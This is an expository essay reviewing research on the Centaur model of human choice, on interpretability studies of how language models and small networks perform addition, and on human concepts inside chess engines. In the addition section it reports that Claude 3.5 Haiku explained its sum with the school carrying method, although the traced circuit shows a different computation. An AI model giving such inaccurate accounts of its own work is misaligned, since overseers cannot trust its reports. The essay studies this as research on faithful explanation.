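The specialist models in this table kept the parameters fitted to the most similar training experiment. On Maggie's farm, the specialist scored close to the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options, so Centaur's large lead there was over a weak baseline.

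The two-step task also matters for the brain scans below. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. The participant then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare flights to the other planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead will switch ships, because the other ship is more likely to fly to that planet. People use both strategies, in different mixtures.

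### Brain activity after training on choices

For the first brain analysis, Binz and colleagues used fMRI scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task, using stories that are not in Psych-101. They recorded the activity in each layer of Centaur and Llama before every choice and after every outcome. They then measured how well a linear model could predict brain activity from these recordings, separately for each participant and brain region. Centaur's activity predicted the brain's better than Llama's did in every comparison (p ≤ 0.001). The internal variables of a conventional cognitive model did much worse. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur's correlation with brain activity peaked at about 0.37.

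The second analysis used scans of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences unrelated to the experiments in Psych-101. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 across layers (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant gain. A 2024 preprint of the paper, titled *Centaur*, described alignment as having increased "although only marginally". The published version omits this remark and describes the main aim as showing that fine-tuning leaves the match to the brain intact. The result supports that claim better than it supports the claim that fine-tuning improves the match.

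So the gain that matters is the one in the first analysis, which came from training on choices alone. It is less clear what the model and the brain have in common. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) ask whether Centaur predicts the brain better only because it predicts behaviour better. A participant's brain must carry information about the coming choice and about whether the last one turned out well. A model trained to predict choices will probably carry the same information in a form that a regression can use. On this reading, the model and the brain share what the task requires, which is Marr's computational level, but may use different procedures to carry it out.

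That probably explains much of the gain. The similarity would still be real, though, and Llama showed less of it after reading the same transcripts. A stricter comparison would fine-tune Llama on the same tasks, but with choices made by a program instead of people. If that model predicted the scans equally well, the gain would come from training on the tasks and not from anything specifically human in the choices.

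Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that high correlations with brain scans are easy to get. They asked ordinary language models to give activity values for 14 brain regions at each step of the task, and these values had an average correlation of up to 0.93 with the real ones. But the instructions included sample values. If some regions are always more active than others, a model can get a high correlation by repeating the sample. Copying would not have helped in Binz and colleagues' analysis, which fitted each region separately. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have copied the sample and that their correlations aren't comparable with Binz and colleagues', so their experiment does little to weaken the original result.

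### Does Centaur use the task?

People in experiments often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, and a model can use this pattern to predict their choices without knowing what the options are. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur for this by separating the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur outperformed specialist models on some tasks even without the task description, but underperformed on others without the earlier choices. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

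Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best and altered the prompt in three ways:

| Condition | What the prompt contained | Tasks on which Centaur beat the specialist models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-free | What the participant saw, chose and earned | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | The same, after an order to answer "J" every time | 4 of 4 |
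| Context-free | Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Centaur still predicted people's choices significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was using some of what the researchers had removed. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The first two conditions are weak evidence for that. Without the instructions, the transcript of the garden task still describes each tree and the points it brought, so a careful reader could work out the rules. The misleading order conflicts with Centaur's training to predict what the participant did. If the transcript shows someone pressing various keys, the best prediction ignores the order. The context-free condition is harder to explain away, because the prompt contains only a string of key presses.

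Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 themselves, though not on Centaur. Across 27 experiments and eight models, they removed one kind of information after another and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

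Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if the models lose nothing and 0 if they do no better than guessing.

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of details | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and choice history only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced Centaur's performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but hiding what participants saw and earned eliminated nearly all of it. Choice history alone was enough for Centaur to perform well on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across tasks.

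The negative values suggest that the test exaggerates the loss. A model that only lacked information could score zero by giving every option equal probability. These models scored below zero, so they must have made confident predictions that were wrong, perhaps because the masked transcripts were unlike anything in their training data.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the predictions for odd-one-out judgements, where the order carries no information, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the participant's previous answer. So models of this kind seem to use the shortcut in some tasks, but it can't explain how well they predict people in general.

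A later study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), introduces Psych-201, a larger collection with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This counts against the idea that Centaur had merely overfitted its training experiments, but it doesn't settle the argument about shortcuts, because a habit of repeating choices could also carry over to new tasks. The study also found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, predict people better with each generation, while the post-trained versions used as assistants fall further behind them.

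### Predicting a person and behaving like one

All of these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in the prompt. Namazova and colleagues argue that a model can do this well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. For example, a player might choose between two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, with the rates swapping after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, missing only the switches. If the same model has to play, it will keep using the first machine long after the rates have swapped.

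Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's play was closer to the simulated learner's. Centaur also made many more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. It more often stuck to old rules and more often abandoned correct ones.

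The two groups disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they know they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play this one by itself, and found that it earned about as much as people did (an average reward of 54.1 compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since a player can earn as much as people do while making a different pattern of choices. Binz and colleagues looked at overall reward and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine at each step.

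Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In a short-term memory test, it could recall up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for people, according to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* notes that its reaction times also differed considerably from people's.

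Both results make sense given how Centaur works. A transformer has access to every digit in its prompt, so 256 digits are no harder to recall than seven. Some transcripts in Psych-101 record that a participant pressed a key "in 381.0ms", and Centaur predicts these reaction times as text. Binz and colleagues found a less direct link to timing. People respond more slowly when a choice is uncertain, and a regression based on how evenly Centaur spread its predictions across the options accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama. But Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this measure comes entirely from the predicted choices, so it isn't independent evidence of how long any process takes.

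The memory test is probably the strongest behavioural evidence that Centaur's internals are not human-like. People forget because their memory is limited. Centaur has no such limit, so when it correctly predicts that someone will forget, it must be reproducing a pattern in the data. Tests that resemble the training experiments don't reveal this difference.

### Whether a model that predicts also explains

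Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long lists to be easier to remember than short ones. They think Centaur's training method would fit such data just as readily as real data. And if Centaur had predicted badly, it would be unclear which idea about the mind had failed, which is why their paper is titled *Not Even Wrong*. Binz and colleagues did show that Centaur predicts some behavior better than other behavior. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of an artificial agent's. But Centaur had already been trained on human data, so this result doesn't show what the same method could have learned from other data, which is what the objection is about.

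Da Pelo and colleagues call it the "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's outputs with the theory that explains the same outputs in people. They list four mechanisms that standard theories attribute to people in the two-step task: learning step by step from rewards, planning with the odds of each flight, keeping information in mind, and a limited memory. They credit Centaur only with keeping information in mind. Their conclusion about limited memory agrees with the digit test. Their conclusions about learning and planning are less secure, because they rest on Centaur's design and not on an examination of its activity. Centaur's weights don't change during a session, but its activity changes as new rewards appear in the prompt, and that activity could hold a running estimate that a probe could look for.

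They also report that ordinary language models predict choices in the two-step task nearly as well as Centaur does. The best of these models scored 0.54, against Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But they had given these models the current round's rewards, which a participant can't know before choosing. Without that information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, about what guessing would score.

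Oh and Gobet offer better evidence that good prediction doesn't show how a model represents a task. With larger corrections than Centaur's, a model of only 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. Eight models from two families, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored within 0.03 of one another. As in the model-recovery simulations, we can't tell from such scores which of the models, if any, represents the tasks as people do. New kinds of task separate models much better than new participants do. On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models' scores spanned 0.24, and larger models did better.

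The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step, so they don't claim to have one already. Oh and Gobet say that models like Centaur don't explain how a person arrives at a choice, but can estimate how predictable people are and so show where existing theories fall short. Orr and colleagues deny that Centaur can lead to a theory at all, because it includes no proposed mechanism that could become part of one.

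The best argument against that last claim is a case study by Binz and colleagues. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. This rule fitted better than three existing theories, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the rule with a weighted average:

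value of a product = σ × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, from the most to the least reliable expert) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

If the best expert likes only product A, while the second and third like only product B, the new formula gives A a score of 1 for any σ and B a score of 2 − 1.25σ. A therefore scores higher when σ is above 0.8, whereas the original rule always ranks B higher. The new formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

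People can read the formula, but the researchers found it by comparing predictions without looking inside Centaur, so Centaur itself may not combine the two strategies this way. Binz and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders as one way to investigate its internals.

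## How a language model adds two numbers

The studies of Centaur mostly compared its predictions with people's choices. Researchers have traced the steps inside a language model on a much simpler task, adding two-digit numbers, and compared them with the method people learn at school.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "calc: 36+59=", the model outputs 95 without writing out any steps. A pupil would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. The model instead mainly uses two parallel paths of computation.

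One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct sum of 36 and 59. The two paths would still give the right answer if the estimate were off by as much as 4. No step has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate is already in the nineties.

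The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a lookup table of one-digit sums, the same table many people have memorised. But one reason for the model to use a table doesn't apply to people. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, that each feature adds up contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Their four contributions would total more than twice the threshold. But the same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would have to be active for at least one of those wrong sums. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network needs intermediate features for particular pairs, which later features can combine.

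### How researchers traced the steps

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to a particular output and by how much. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. To make an attribution graph, researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what the MLPs do to a layer's activity rather than the activity itself, so researchers can trace how one feature affects the next. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

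For each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute's activity differs from the model's, and hold the attention pattern fixed. One feature's contribution to another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the features with little influence on the output, typically leaving a tenth of them and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

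The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside the original model, setting each chosen group to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, with the tens digit unchanged and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The labels therefore predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always its new value.

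### The same feature in citations and astronomical tables

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts with no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement had begun at minute 6, and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

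The citation example is stronger evidence than the original sum that the feature's label is right. A feature that responded only to text that looks like "36+59" would not be active in a citation, and changing it would not alter the year in the expected way. Addition features can also contribute to a result that the model does not output. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but because the sum still has to be multiplied by 3, they also help activate the features that lead to 27.

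### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding each circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of tens of words.

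Some failures come from holding attention fixed. When the model chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it took the letter B from the right option, but not how it identified that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added attention to the graphs. Other failures come from the corrections, which nobody can interpret. In the graph for one deliberately garbled request, nearly everything at the garbled words was a correction. The substitute may also produce the same activity as the model through different steps, and its predictions about the effects of an intervention become less accurate over later layers. Neuronpedia reports that researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have worked with Anthropic to replicate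 and extend the method.

### The model's explanation of its own sum

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same estimating and lookup features as before, so the reply described a correct way to add the numbers but not how the model had found the sum.

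Training can produce this mismatch because it rewards the answer and the explanation separately. When a training text contains "36 + 59 = 95" with no working, training strengthens whatever internal process makes 95 more likely, even if nobody would teach that method. When a text explains a sum, the model gets better at predicting the words people use, which usually describe carrying. Training doesn't check whether the explanation matches the computation. Anthropic gives essentially this account, but infers it from how training works rather than from an experiment.

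A person comparing only transcripts would rate both the answer and the explanation as human-like. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a separate computation, which may not use whatever produced the answer and could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. An explanation that omits a cause doesn't show whether the cause played a part, so researchers have to examine the computation that produced the answer. In the self-report tests covered by *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a linear probe that saw only the input did as well as the model, so success on those tests is no evidence that a model has access to its internal states.

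It may be possible to narrow the gap. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to give explanations that match the results of interpretability methods, and reports evidence that the models drew on information about their own internals that other models lacked. A model that writes its working before the answer can also use each written carry in the next step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines this case by giving models partly finished column additions and changing only the carry.

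People also give wrong accounts of their own decisions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported on choices they had made through a brain-computer interface. Misleading feedback influenced their reports, especially when the internal evidence for a choice was weak. Some people were very confident in reports that were wrong. So a false explanation doesn't by itself distinguish a model from a person.

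### Addition by rotation

Researchers can study a small network that learns only one kind of sum much more completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which is clock-face arithmetic with 113 numbers instead of 12. They found that the network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

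An ordinary clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30° further round, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine gives a point's height above the centre, and the sine its distance to the right:

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 390°, the same as 30° | 0.866 | 0.5 |

The network gets the last row from the first two by using trigonometric identities, where A and B are the two angles:

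cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The result is at 30°, where the clock shows 1. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the result. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

If the 113 numbers were placed in order around one circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, and an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these steps apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

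When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. Few people would add two numbers with cosines, but anyone who knows the trigonometric identities can follow this network's method and predict the effect of changing it.

### Two circuits, or one

Networks may learn different methods for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, in a network whose attention was held constant. The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 10 and 3 is close to the centre, in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. But the point halfway between opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre, which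 has no direction. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two inputs are far apart on the circle, and Zhong and colleagues observed this. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula 75%. Combining several circles compensated for the weak spots.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the units by frequency, and examined each group as a whole instead of one unit at a time. In both networks, the units' inputs formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds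 one general method in both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' scores remain, so the disagreement is partly about how closely two algorithms must match to count as the same. It still shows how hard circuits are to read. Specialists disagree about which algorithm one of these networks uses, even though the networks are tiny, researchers can inspect every weight, and the correct answers are known.

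Reading a circuit can also depend on using the right mathematics. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that their method was less interpretable than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to an analysis designed for addition. Numbers written as powers of the same base can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, without changing the network, the frequencies became sparse and the algorithm readable.

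### Rotation in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar structure in three language models trained on ordinary text, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled each number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral. On the circles, 36 + 59 looks like this:

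| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so the other circles help when the activity is noisy.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This restored support for the right answer about 86% as much as inserting the model's actual activity for the right number did. A general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions achieved 73%. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix for the sum,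 though they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities. The helix also explained division and some other tasks less well, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

Ameisen and colleagues see the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as coarse and fine versions of this method, but some features, such as those for sums beginning with 9, do not fit a description based on circles. The two studies used different models and tools, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models.

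The language models' circles repeat every 10 and 100 numbers, which also suggests that human text taught the models to group numbers by their decimal digits. Nanda and colleagues' network never saw decimal digits, and its circles have no connection with 10. Learning from human text still did not make the language models use the school method of addition.

### Longer sums and larger models

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the leading models tested did poorly on addition as the numbers got longer. Most often, the models either shifted one number into the wrong columns or made carrying errors in borderline cases, where a column's digits add up to 9 or 10. Pupils make both mistakes too. These errors made up 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the column errors often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, possibly because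 the models split numbers into tokens of several digits, which is not why pupils misalign numbers on paper. The study examined only the models' outputs, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Making a model larger may not be enough to make it add the way people do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that small transformers learned the digits of a sum in the reverse of the order in which people work them out. The pattern persisted when the network grew from about 10 million parameters to 100 million, and in a fine-tuned language model with about a billion, though these are all very small models by current standards.

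Some language models do represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) maps the internal activity of models adding several numbers at once. The activity forms a cluster for each digit, and within each cluster it separates by the carry from the column to the right. This is a reason not to assume that all addition works like 36 + 59, though the map alone doesn't show that the models use the carry as a pupil would.

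### Reading a circuit when the answer is known

The circuit for 36 + 59 is the clearest example so far of a learned procedure that people can largely read even though it differs from the one they are taught. But arithmetic is unusually easy to read, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all of them. On these plots, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and the 6-and-9 feature appears as a regular grid.

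Even so, the researchers mislabelled many features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. They first thought the 6-and-9 feature responded to any sum ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next in those examples. A complete plot reveals the mistake, since a feature for all sums ending in 5 would also be active for 7 + 8. Researchers can't make such a plot for most concepts, including the medical diagnoses and the concepts shared across languages that Lindsey and colleagues describe in the same study, so they have to rely on the kind of examples that misled them about addition. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for features involved in refusing requests, where many slightly different features may look alike.

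The parts of the circuit, such as "ends in 6" and "about 92", are also concepts people already have, and only the way the model combines them was unexpected. Researchers could read the rotating networks because mathematicians already knew the identities they use, and could read the multiplication network once someone tried the right known transformation. None of these cases tests whether people can learn to read a concept they don't already have.

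## Chess models and concepts beyond human play

A model that plays or reasons better than any person might use concepts that nobody has yet. Chris Olah, a pioneer of neural-network interpretability, drew a curve of what might happen in that case. Evan Hubinger described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, and warned that the account was his own interpretation.

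The curve plots how easily people can understand a model against how strong the model is. Simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing, Olah thinks, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts then get crisper as models approach human level. Olah's example was the image network InceptionV1, which he found easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He guessed that past human level, concepts stay crisp but become alien, so models become harder to understand again. Hubinger thinks this last drop may only apply to people working without AI assistance.

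Olah later commented in a forum discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He had noticed that a digit classifier with no hidden layer was easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer was very hard, and larger image networks were easier again, but he had not checked this systematically. He also listed other possible causes. Weaker networks may overfit, learning features that suit only particular training pictures, larger ones may use less superposition, or the trend may be specific to vision.

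Neel Nanda, who helped work out how a small network adds by rotation, doubted that the curve fits language models. Tiny transformers were fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones, the opposite of what Olah saw in image networks. Another participant suggested that the curve might still hold if its height measured the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the share. A one-layer transformer would then score low because it does very little, even if people can explain almost all of it.

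### Scale and legibility in vision models

The first large test of the rising part of the curve, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023), found no rise in interpretability. Volunteers looked at pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. Across nine models, units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in those trained on larger datasets, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

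That study is now mostly of historical interest, because Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures that revealed almost nothing about the unit, volunteers should have scored 50%. Instead, they scored 60.0% on one of the nine networks and 53.6% on another, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to. When scores were measured from these baselines instead of from 50%, the two networks swapped places in the ranking.

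In the replacement test, volunteers studied a feature from a sparse autoencoder and then either clicked where it would be active in a new picture or described it in words. All four large general-purpose models did worse than an ordinary image classifier of the same size. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the classifier scored 86 and the others between 71 and 80. Two properties predicted legibility, namely whether features responded to small regions of a picture and whether the model sorted objects into broad categories as people do. Performance on other visual tasks and agreement with people's finer judgements of similarity did not predict it. These results modestly support inferring that human-like representations are legible, since they cover only six models. They also give a reason to distrust impressions of legibility, because volunteers were most confident about the features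 of DINOv2, on which they clicked least accurately.

None of this covers the last part of Olah's curve, where models surpass people. AI has now reached that region. Anthropic's AI, Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Researchers have looked for superhuman concepts most thoroughly in chess, where programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and centuries of theory record what people know.

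### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. Together they play far better than any person.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on the network's internal activity to test whether it contained human concepts. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine that scores positions with hand-written terms such as mobility and king safety, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. The probes found many of these concepts. After ten layers, a probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes often did better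 on the internal activity than on the raw board, so the network was computing these concepts rather than just passing the position through its layers.

AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have picked up these concepts by imitation. They probably arise from the game itself, because keeping track of threats to the king helps any player win. Human training data therefore isn't necessary for human-like concepts, and finding such concepts in a model trained on human data doesn't show that they came from the data.

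Probes failed to find some human concepts, many of them about pawns. Others, including threats and the difference in material between the two sides, were easy to find in early layers but much harder to find in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggested that the network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. By contrast, a probe for whether the player faces a threat of checkmate became more accurate all the way through the network.

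One of the mismatches has an explanation that any chess player would understand. Among the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off, 12 had an estimate too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before scoring the result, so its scoring formula can ignore them, but AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them.

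### What a failed probe shows

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. It plays without search at about 2750 Elo, the level of top grandmasters. They probed it for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers conclude, more boldly, that early layers represent chess much as people do and that later ones drift towards alien representations.

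Lomasov and colleagues also tested probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions, and the researchers infer that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. They summarise the drop as 10–20%, but the drops for individual concepts range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. For knight outposts, the best probe's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

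Some of that drop may come from the probe. A probe trained on standard positions can learn shortcuts that fail on other positions, even if the network represents the concept the same way in both games. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did even worse, but they had only 40 training examples of each concept.

The decline with depth also has other possible explanations. The network receives the board as a string of tokens, followed by a token for the move under consideration. Two of the three probes read only that last token, so they would miss any information about a knight outpost that remained in the board tokens. The third probe read every token and also became less accurate with depth, but it was weak from the start, with average scores of 57% to 67% on standard chess. Concepts may also disappear from late layers because the network has less use for a general description of the position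 near the output, where it only has to judge a move.

AlphaZero is a stronger player, and its late layers don't show the same loss. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for strategic concepts from the same collection of positions that Lomasov and colleagues used for standard chess. Their method correctly separated positions with and without a concept 92% of the time in the last layer before AlphaZero's network splits into its two outputs, and 90% of the time in a layer that leads to the choice of move. The two studies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and the sets of concepts differ, but they count against a general rule that stronger play drives human concepts out of the deeper layers.

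### Late layers that favour safety

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked more directly at late layers in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They fed the activity of each of its 15 layers straight into the output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In a tournament between these truncated versions, playing strength rose slowly through the middle layers and then sharply from about layer 11, climbing from an Elo of about 1100 to almost 2300. If superhuman play required concepts unfamiliar to humans, these late layers would be a natural place to find them.

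The change in late layers was easy to describe in human terms. Earlier layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while later ones gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. In some puzzles this caution was a mistake, because a middle layer had already chosen the winning move, usually a sacrifice, and the final output replaced it with a quieter one.

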